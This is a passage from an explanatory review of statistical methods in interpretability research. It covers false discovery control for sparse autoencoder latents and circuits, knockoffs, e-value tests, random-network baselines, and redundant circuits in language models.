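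They then examined 248 latents that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opened with "Okay, the biggest issue", and it had to activate the latent at more than half its normal maximum. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning, and it had to activate the latent at less than a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and Gemini classified 236 with high confidence as false leads.

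A thorough search for counterexamples might also reject latents with accurate labels. Running the same search on latents whose labels are uncontroversial, such as one for French text, would show how often this happens.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top latents in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the amplification probably disrupted the model's answers in general. The drops therefore reveal little about whether the latents represent reasoning. The study also doesn't rule out that reasoning is spread across many latents.

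### Can benchmarks identify good SAEs?

Researchers could avoid some of these problems if they could tell which SAEs are better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. The audit repeated each measure on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and checked three of the measures against the truth on artificial data with 16,384 known underlying directions.

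Two of the measures, both based on the work of Marks and colleagues, performed poorly. Spurious Correlation Removal automates the gender experiment by removing the latents most associated with an unwanted signal. An artificial SAE that contained the true directions scored lower on it than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents instead of 10, SAEs closer to the truth tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether removing the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms only the classifier for that class. With 10 latents removed, its scores were unrelated to how close an SAE was to the truth. With 500 removed, scores on both measures fell as SAEs trained, which would wrongly imply that an untrained SAE is better.

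The most reliable measure uses simple classifiers trained on a few latents at a time, across 113 datasets. Its scores varied by only 0.2% between seeds, but similar SAEs were hard to tell apart even with this measure.

The audit shows that successfully removing a signal is poor evidence that the latents match the model's own concepts. It doesn't overturn the original gender result, which Marks and colleagues measured directly on balanced data.

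SAEs have passed a more direct test on one task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared them with directions computed from known labels, using the sentences about John and Mary. To get the direction for "Mary", for example, they averaged GPT-2's activations over prompts in which Mary is the right answer and subtracted the overall average. Some newer kinds of SAE could change the names in the model's internal representation about as well as these directions could. But those SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself, whereas safety researchers usually use SAEs trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues also saw SAEs split single concepts into many latents.

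### Circuits made of neurons

The case for latents rested partly on the claim that neuron circuits are far too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows that much of the difference in size came from what earlier researchers counted as a neuron. Each neuron in an MLP computes a number, and a matrix then mixes these numbers into the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons used the mixed outputs. On the subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, using the numbers before mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When neurons were scored with RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE circuits of similar size.

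The same paper repeats one of Anthropic's attribution graphs with neurons as nodes. In this example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which means getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The graph had 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five groups altered the model's answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

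Neurons have clear advantages as candidates for a statistical test. They are part of the model, so everyone who studies it has the same list, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. But a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The explanation left out most of the 257 neurons, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is easy to mislabel.

### What the dictionary leaves out

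Procedures that control the FDR can be applied to latents, but they cover only the latents in the dictionary, the set of directions an SAE has learned. Suppose ten concepts influence whether a model lies, and the dictionary has latents for six. A search that finds exactly those six has an FDP of zero and a power of 100% even though it misses the other four concepts, because both figures are calculated only over the candidates.

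Such gaps exist in practice. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which a researcher using another seed would not have had available to test.

The error terms in a sparse feature circuit measure part of what a list of latents misses. If they carry 30% of the effect of changing the prompt, even a perfect list of latents can't account for that 30%, and researchers should report it alongside the FDR. This figure doesn't include absorbed concepts, because the SAE still reconstructs them as part of another latent.

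## Which formal error controls have been tried on model components?

Most of the searches described so far end with a ranking or a hand-chosen threshold. Since 2024, a few researchers have used formal hypothesis tests instead. They don't all count the same thing as an error, so a 5% error rate in one study doesn't mean the same as 5% in another. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) name explainable AI as a topic to which statisticians can contribute, but they discuss FDR control only briefly.

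### Testing a finished circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of these attempts, tests whole circuits. It uses six that other researchers had already built or discovered. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a working network, so the right circuit is known in advance. Two were the GPT-2 circuits for the John and Mary task and for "greater-than". The other two came from toy models. The induction circuit, from a two-layer model, continues repeated text (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"), and the docstring circuit, from a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

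They set three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the true share lies between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the score of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no redundant edges.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
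|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | identical by design | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| John and Mary | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | disputed |

The docstring entry is disputed because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges stood out from irrelevant ones and that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed.

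In the first two tests, a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, so passing is easier with less data. With 10 prompts, a circuit that beats the model on 2 of them would pass the equivalence test (p = 0.18), while one that beats it on 20 of 100 would clearly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference. The independence test may have missed one in the induction circuit, which passed on a dataset of only 40 text sequences.

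The minimality test is the only one that corrects for multiple testing, using a Bonferroni correction across all the edges in the circuit. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records how much the score changes. Repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times shows how much removing an irrelevant edge usually changes the score. For each edge in the real circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it has a larger effect than removing more than 90% of these irrelevant edges. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore means the edge is redundant.

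This Bonferroni correction limits the chance of calling a necessary edge redundant, but someone looking for mechanisms mainly wants to avoid keeping redundant edges. A stricter correction keeps more of them. Suppose an edge matters more than 880 of 1,000 irrelevant edges. Its p-value is about 0.02, so it would count as redundant at the 0.05 threshold if tested alone. In a circuit of 100 edges, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, so the same edge counts as necessary.

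Even so, the test showed that many edges could be removed. When the researchers deleted edges starting with the least important, they could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges with no loss of faithfulness, and about 20% of the John and Mary circuit's edges with little change.

Because the strict tests are hard to pass, Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. To pass at the 5% level, a circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The two GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits that had 90% of the full model's edges, and the two toy-model circuits beat random circuits that had 30%.

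A circuit can beat nearly all random circuits by including the edges a task needs, even if it also contains many useless ones. For example, if a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with 90% probability, only 0.5% of random circuits will contain all 50.

Removing a circuit was even less informative. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But in both GPT-2 tasks, it also did more damage than removing the entire model, which meant replacing every activation with its value from a contrasting prompt. This did not happen when the researchers set activations to zero instead. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

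None of these tests accounts for the search that produced the circuit, so they will make a circuit look better than it is if an algorithm used the same prompts to pick it from thousands of candidates.

### Knockoffs on latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, was the first to apply knockoffs to SAE latents, aiming to find those associated with a text's sentiment. Enkhbayar ran Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative, and recorded the activations of 32,768 latents from one layer. Estimating the correlations among the latents reliably requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation.

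Enkhbayar then made a knockoff copy of each of the 512 latents and calculated W, the size of a latent's coefficient in a penalised regression minus the size of its copy's. At a target FDR of 10%, the threshold for W was 0.158, and 129 latents passed.

The preselection doesn't bias the test because it ignores the labels. But it discards 98% of the dictionary, including any latent that is rarely active yet highly informative, and the 10% applies only to the remaining latents.

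A more serious problem with the guarantee is that the method, like all model-X knockoffs, requires knowing the latents' joint distribution, which Enkhbayar approximated as Gaussian. Enkhbayar acknowledges this in the abstract but claims FDR control "regardless of the underlying distribution" in the introduction. The approximation is poor for sparse latents. One of the highest-scoring latents is active on 5% of the sentences and exactly zero on the rest, and it is never negative, whereas a Gaussian copy is often negative and almost never exactly zero. The copies match the originals' averages and linear correlations but little else. If a latent with no link to sentiment tends to be active on the same sentences as one that has such a link, it may carry information that its copy lacks and be selected for that reason. Nobody has measured how far this moves the true FDR from 10%.

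Some of the supporting evidence is circular because it compares the latents on W, the same statistic used to select them. Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and that the two groups differ by 1.79 standard deviations. Sorting Gaussian noise and comparing the top quarter with the rest gives a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations by the same formula.

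Enkhbayar also calls the latents with the most negative W, down to −0.445, "actively misleading". Such values are expected under this method, because a latent with no link to the label is as likely to score below its copy as above it. With 129 findings and a target of 10%, the rule allows up to 11 latents with a W of −0.158 or lower. A new random set of copies would probably give a different list of the most negative latents.

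A latent can fail to pass for lack of data, so it also doesn't follow that 75% of the latents are noise or spurious. If none of the 512 latents had a link to sentiment, about half would beat their copies, but 332 did and 180 did not. The excess of 152 suggests that at least 30% have some link to sentiment, compared with the 25% that passed. A 10% FDR limits the average proportion of false findings over repeated studies, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's statement that "at most 10%" of these 129 findings are false.

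### Association is not use

Even with perfect copies, the test would show only that the 129 latents are associated with human-written labels. It does not measure what Pythia-70M does with the latents. A latent that detects the word "terrible" will predict a negative label whether or not the model uses it to determine sentiment. Enkhbayar concedes this and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

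*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that this is a problem for every score based on observed activations. Suppose two activations are always equal in natural text, but the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first finds a perfect association, with a slope of 1, even though changing only the first has no effect on the output. More natural text won't reveal this, because the two activations never differ in it.

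They also measured the problem in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. They scored latents with FDFI, an importance measure that allows for correlation between latents, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select among them. They then steered the model with each selected latent to measure its effect. FDFI ranked the latent with the largest effect first in 3 of 28 cases, while attribution patching, applied to the same latents, did so in 16.

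In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Zeroing FDFI's top-ranked latent barely changed that rate, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Nasermoghadasi, 2026) has the same limitation. It searched for latents in GPT-2 that respond differently when the model gets the John and Mary task wrong. Such latents might help predict failures, but they don't necessarily cause them.

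### Tests on what the text contains

When researchers are studying the text rather than the model, an association is enough. *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses latents to help economists analyse material such as open-ended survey answers. For each answer, the method records a one for every latent that is active on at least one token and a zero for every other latent. In a randomised trial, it then tests for each latent whether the share of ones differs between the treated and untreated groups. There may be a few hundred answers and tens of thousands of latents.

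Carlson controls the k-FWER, the probability of making k or more false discoveries. When k is 1, this is the ordinary FWER. The simplest way to control it is to use a threshold of k × 0.05 / m for each of m tests. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most k × 0.05, so the chance of k or more can't exceed 5%. For a million tests and k = 6, the threshold is 3 × 10⁻⁷, six times Bonferroni's. Carlson's procedure detects more than this rule because it takes the correlations between the tests into account, whatever form they have. Its guarantee holds only in large samples and for small k.

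A discovery here is a fact about the people who wrote the answers, for example that the treated group mentions inflation more often. The language model is used only to measure the answers, and the test does not examine how the model works. The statistical procedure might still be useful for patching scores, which are also numerous and correlated.

The weak point is Carlson's assumption that each latent has a single, interpretable meaning. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption breaks this assumption, because a latent for a general topic may stay inactive on some of the topic's words. The treated group could then appear to avoid the topic when it only uses different words, and the error control would not reveal the mistake.

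*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini et al., 2026) addresses a related problem in data from randomised trials, where several latents can respond to the same treatment effect. The method divides the data into strata and repeats the search within them to separate the distinct effects. Mencattini et al. tested it on a trial in experimental ecology.

### Testing latents by betting

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026 workshop) combines FDR control with interventions. For each latent, the method compares paired runs of the model with and without that latent and accumulates evidence that the model depends on it. The evidence is expressed as an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

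An e-value is like the capital of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. In a simplified version, the null hypothesis is that removing a latent is as likely to raise the score of the right answer as to lower it. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each prompt, bets half the current capital on "lower" at even odds. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit.

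Reaching 20 units is therefore unlikely, because if it happened more than one time in twenty, the average capital would exceed 1. Ville's inequality extends this to the whole game. When the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check the capital after every prompt and stop at any point, which is what "anytime-valid" means. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because someone who recalculates one after every prompt will eventually see it fall below 0.05, even if there is no effect.

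To handle many latents at once, Khera uses e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. It sorts K latents from the largest e-value to the smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

K / (k × α),

where α is the target FDR. It then reports the top k.

The proof adds up what each false discovery contributes to the FDP, which is 1/k in a list of k. A reported latent has an e-value of at least K/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/K times its e-value. The FDP is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all latents with no effect. There are at most K of these latents, and their e-values each average at most 1, so the average FDP is at most α. Averages add up whether or not the e-values are correlated, so the guarantee holds under any dependence. This is an advantage for latents, because their effects are correlated in ways that nobody has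 modelled.

The required evidence rises steeply with the number of candidates, but the required number of prompts rises much more slowly, because the gambler's capital grows exponentially with each prompt. The table gives both for a 5% target. The gambler stakes half the capital when removing the latent lowers the score on 90% of prompts, and a fifth when removing it lowers the score on 60%.

| Candidates | Findings | E-value needed for each | Prompts if 90% go down | Prompts if 60% go down |
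|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 6 | 297 | about 20 | about 283 |
| 89 | 1 | 1,780 | about 26 | about 372 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200,000 | about 42 | about 607 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 20,000,000 | about 57 | about 835 |

A single finding among a million candidates needs about 67,000 times as much evidence as each of six findings among 89, but only about three times as many prompts. Most of the computation goes into running the model separately for each latent. Testing a million latents on 57 prompts each takes 57 million runs, although one can stop testing a latent early if its capital collapses.

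Using e-values also reduces power. Applying e-BH is the same as applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 1/e, which is usually larger than the best available p-value. If removing a latent lowers the score on 20 prompts out of 20, a standard sign test gives a p-value of about 0.000001. Starting with one unit and betting half of the current total on each prompt gives an e-value of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, so 1/e is only 0.0003.

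Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task and selected six at a false discovery rate of 5%. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with a Gaussian approximation selected none in the same data.

That comparison is unfair because, at a target of 5%, the standard knockoff threshold can't report fewer than 20 findings, so it could not have reported just these six. The two methods also test different hypotheses, since knockoffs test for an association and Khera's method tests for an effect of removal. Still, the result shows that e-BH suits searches where only a few latents matter, which is probably the usual case for a specific behaviour.

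Khera's method made no false discoveries in ten runs of a synthetic task where the right answers were known. This is reassuring, but ten runs are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. A method that made false discoveries in one run in twenty would still have a 60% chance of making none in ten runs.

### What a removal test leaves open

The guarantee covers only the 89 candidates, and it requires choosing them without using the prompts they are tested on. The test also checks for necessity, so it will miss latents that can substitute for each other, which lowers its power but doesn't raise the FDR.

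Removing almost anything disturbs a network a little, so a latent can also pass for that reason alone. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a check that selects latents on one part of the data and measures the effect of removing them on another. The check also measures the effect of removing control latents that are active about as often and as strongly. The latents that matter should have larger effects than the controls, but a larger effect still doesn't prove that a latent has the right label.

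Labels are easiest to check for latents that respond to only one token in the model's vocabulary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses these as test cases in a study of 3.9 million latents from six models and three families of SAE. It sets latents to zero and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the resulting changes in the output. It finds that single-token latents are concentrated in the early layers and that removing them can significantly lower the model's scores. But latents for deception or test awareness would not have such simple meanings.

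### Certifying a score while the experiment runs

Interpretability researchers often look at their results after a hundred prompts, adjust something and continue. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the betting approach to give patching scores confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers do this. The method runs a separate betting game against each possible value of the true average score. It rules out a value once the capital in that game reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. The researcher can stop as soon as the whole interval lies above a chosen target.

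Asiaee applied this to circuits of different sizes for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The score is the share of the original answer that returns when the circuit's activations are restored, and it is capped to stay between 0 and 1.

| Heads in circuit | Average score | Samples to certify at least 0.90 | Samples to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
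| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

An older type of interval based only on the range of the scores needed 1,875 samples to certify the largest circuit at 0.90 and couldn't certify the smallest within 2,000. Betting needs fewer samples because it uses the low variance of the scores.

The table also shows that a certificate is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A circuit of three heads is almost as easy to certify at 0.90 as one of 13. The three heads copy the name to the output, so their activations from the original prompt already contain the result of the earlier heads' computation. Restoring those activations recovers the answer but doesn't show how the model computed it.

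A certificate also depends on the interventions used. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a small image classifier and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping activations between images. The two networks agreed on 99% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are accurate, but reporting only the first would make the reduced network seem much closer to the original. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a quantity reliably and choosing one that captures the mechanism.

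The intervals are valid for a single component or circuit chosen in advance. For a scan of many components, Asiaee recommends a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of components, and names FDR control with e-values as the next step. Khera's procedure already uses e-values to control FDR for individual latents. Extending it to edges and circuits would also require deciding which circuits to count as candidates, since even 100 edges can form about 10³⁰ subsets.

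## What do these methods find in a network that has learned nothing?

Researchers can check a search method by running it where there is nothing to find. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They looked for voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) where the signal changed while the photographs were shown. Like many brain researchers at the time, they used an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001 and ignored very small clusters. The analysis found activity in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass that threshold by chance, and standard smoothing makes neighbouring voxels pass together. When the researchers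 controlled the FDR or the FWER instead, no voxels were significant, even at a lenient threshold of 25%. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize and, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, changed how researchers think about such corrections.

### A random network that seems to detect sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model. The researchers replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, removing everything it had learned in training. They ran the network on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and extracted the main patterns of variation in each layer. Some of these patterns correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

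The correlations are like the salmon's brain activity because the researchers tested many patterns without correction. They don't expect the correlations to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

The probe's success is not due to chance. A random network still gives each word its own fixed list of numbers, so a sentence's average activation retains traces of its words, and the probe can learn which traces go with bad reviews. Suppose it classifies 600 of 1,000 new sentences correctly. Guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of 16, so the p-value is around 10⁻¹⁰, which would pass a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. The correction can't filter out this result because the null hypothesis, that the activations contain no information about sentiment, is false. But rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise sentiment.

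### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or the researchers didn't correct for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, no circuit of ten heads can reproduce a behaviour that needs fifty.
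- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researchers measure one thing and report another, as when they can read sentiment from a network's activations and report that the network computes it.

FDR control addresses only part of estimation error, the chance findings from testing many candidates. It doesn't make a circuit more stable across seeds or settings, and the other three problems would remain even with unlimited data. The random-BERT correlations are an estimation error, and the probe is a mismatch. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest of the four problems.

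### Testing against random networks

The paper's remedy for many mismatches is to change the null hypothesis. Instead of comparing a result with guessing, researchers compare it with what the same method finds in random networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the network's weights, apply the whole method again and record the new score. Repeat this B times.
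3. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the trained network were another random one, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would come first one time in 21. With 100 random networks, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

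Comparing a model with 100 random networks is enough to test a single claim about it, but not to search through its components. At a target FDR of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would yield no discoveries unless at least about 20% of all components outscored every random network. To report 200 components out of a million at the same target, researchers would need at least 99,999 random networks.

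*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probes, using 100 random networks each time:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better |
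| Location of a place from its name | Pythia-160M | Much better | Final layers clearly better |

The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. The second row also doesn't mean that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so knowing the word is often enough to tell its part of speech, and even random layers preserve information about which word it is.

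For the location probe, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Most of the model's apparent map of the world was therefore already in its embeddings.

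### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. Some had entirely random weights, while one kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

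Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of when each latent activates. The latent's score was based on how well Llama could then judge whether marked tokens in a text matched the explanation. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Trained and randomised scores differed more for small models. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

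Trained and randomised models did differ in the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent, which measures how widely its activity is spread across tokens. A latent that responds only to "span" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise this way. But high entropy alone doesn't make a latent meaningful, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. A convincing latent needs both a good explanation score and activity across many tokens.

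Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* accepted the results but attributed them to the scoring, because latents that respond to one token are the easiest to explain and a random network has plenty of them. They also pointed out that when Anthropic tried a random one-layer model in 2023, its researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the latents that responded to more than one token. Both points are compatible with the conclusion of Heap and colleagues. They claim only that a high average explanation score doesn't show that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing from one.

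Later experiments found other ways to tell trained networks from untrained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also got high explanation scores from SAEs on a random GPT-2, but the latents did not reappear when they retrained the SAEs from different seeds. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for 175 features in models' activations without an SAE. None of the 175 reached the required score in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings. It uses only one random version of each model, which can reveal a large gap but can't give a p-value below 1/2.

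One can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set either the directions of the latents or the patterns that activate them to random values, froze those values, and trained the rest. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding latents for known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

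The comparison is less damning for one of the baselines because that baseline can learn a lot. It let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed above 0.8. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

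### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interventions don't automatically solve the problem. Causal abstraction uses them to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For the task with John and Mary, the algorithm might first record whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B ... A gave to B") or ABBA, and then use that to choose the answer. Researchers look for the part of the activations that holds this record, swap it between two sentences, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

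To look for an algorithm in a network, researchers train a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most restrict the map to linear functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used small neural networks instead and reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. It also fitted the algorithm to trained models that were too small to learn the task.

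Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still produce every answer, and that the network solves the task. The last assumption excludes random networks, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments with them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the experiments, however, the maps worked on sentences that weren't used to train them.

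A flexible map can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Linear maps are much less prone to this, and in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model they came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had been trained. But using only linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way. Patching a whole head or neuron avoids this particular problem because it involves no trained map.

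### Which null answers which question?

A random network is only one possible comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others and recommends that researchers state which they used. The main options test different claims:

| Comparison | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Text and architecture | Could these alone produce the result? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the embeddings learned | Do the layers add anything? |
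| One block reinitialised | Everything learned outside the block | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | All linear information | Are individual neurons special, or would any directions do? |
| Shuffled labels | Trained network and text | Could the method fit arbitrary labels equally well? |
| Early checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Did the result appear when the network learned the behaviour? |

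Comparing a result with the wrong baseline can make it look better than it is. The probe on random BERT would pass a test with shuffled labels, because the true labels are easier to predict than shuffled ones. Rotating the activations wouldn't expose the problem either, since an ordinary linear probe can adjust its weights to match the rotation and reach the same accuracy. Only a comparison with other random networks shows that the probe's success doesn't depend on training.

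These controls rarely need much compute when the method needs little. Reinitialising a block or rotating activations takes at most one extra forward pass per input. Controls for SAEs need more compute because each random network needs its own SAE.

### Is a random network too easy to beat?

A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so outperforming the random one is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. A component that only keeps sentences grammatical would easily pass this test, even if a researcher had labelled it a deception component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this kind of test a low bar.

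A random network is an especially weak baseline for patching. It does not consistently give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so the average effect of each of its components on the right answer is close to zero. Comparing a trained component with random ones therefore adds little to the ordinary test of whether the trained component's average effect is zero.

A random network can also differ from a trained one in irrelevant ways, such as the size of its weights. Heap and colleagues found that random networks whose typical weight size matched the trained model's resembled it more closely than its untrained version did. A method could therefore distinguish a trained model from its untrained version partly by detecting larger weights.

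A stricter comparison uses a network that has learned nearly everything except the behaviour being studied. Pythia-410M, for example, begins to learn the task with John and Mary at around training step 3,000. A checkpoint from shortly before that has already learned a good deal about words but can't yet do the task. If a component scores equally well in that checkpoint and in a later one that can do the task, it probably isn't what makes the task possible. This comparison can still mislead if the component formed early and the model only later learned to use it.

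## What counts as a false discovery when several circuits explain the same behaviour?

Suppose a model's output depends on two components with activations m₁ and m₂:

output = min(1, m₁ + m₂)

Both activations are normally 1, so their sum is 2 and the output is 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero lowers it to 0. A researcher who removes components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Attribution patching from the normal prompt gives the same result, because the output's slope is zero whenever the sum is above 1.

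Other methods give different results. If both components start at zero, restoring either one brings back the full output, so each gets a perfect score. An algorithm that prunes components one by one removes the first one it tests, keeps the second because the output now depends on it, and returns a circuit with one component. Testing them in the opposite order gives a circuit containing only the other component. Both circuits reproduce the model's output perfectly, but they share no components.

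Whether reporting m₁ is a false discovery therefore depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that removing a component has no effect, it is true for both components, and a list naming both has an FDP of 100%. If the null hypothesis is that restoring a component has no effect, the same list has an FDP of 0%.

### Self-repair in language models

Something similar happens in language models, except that other components often change what they do when one is disabled. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts about facts and disabled one attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and partly made up for the loss. This was surprising because the model's developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that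 it learns to work without them.

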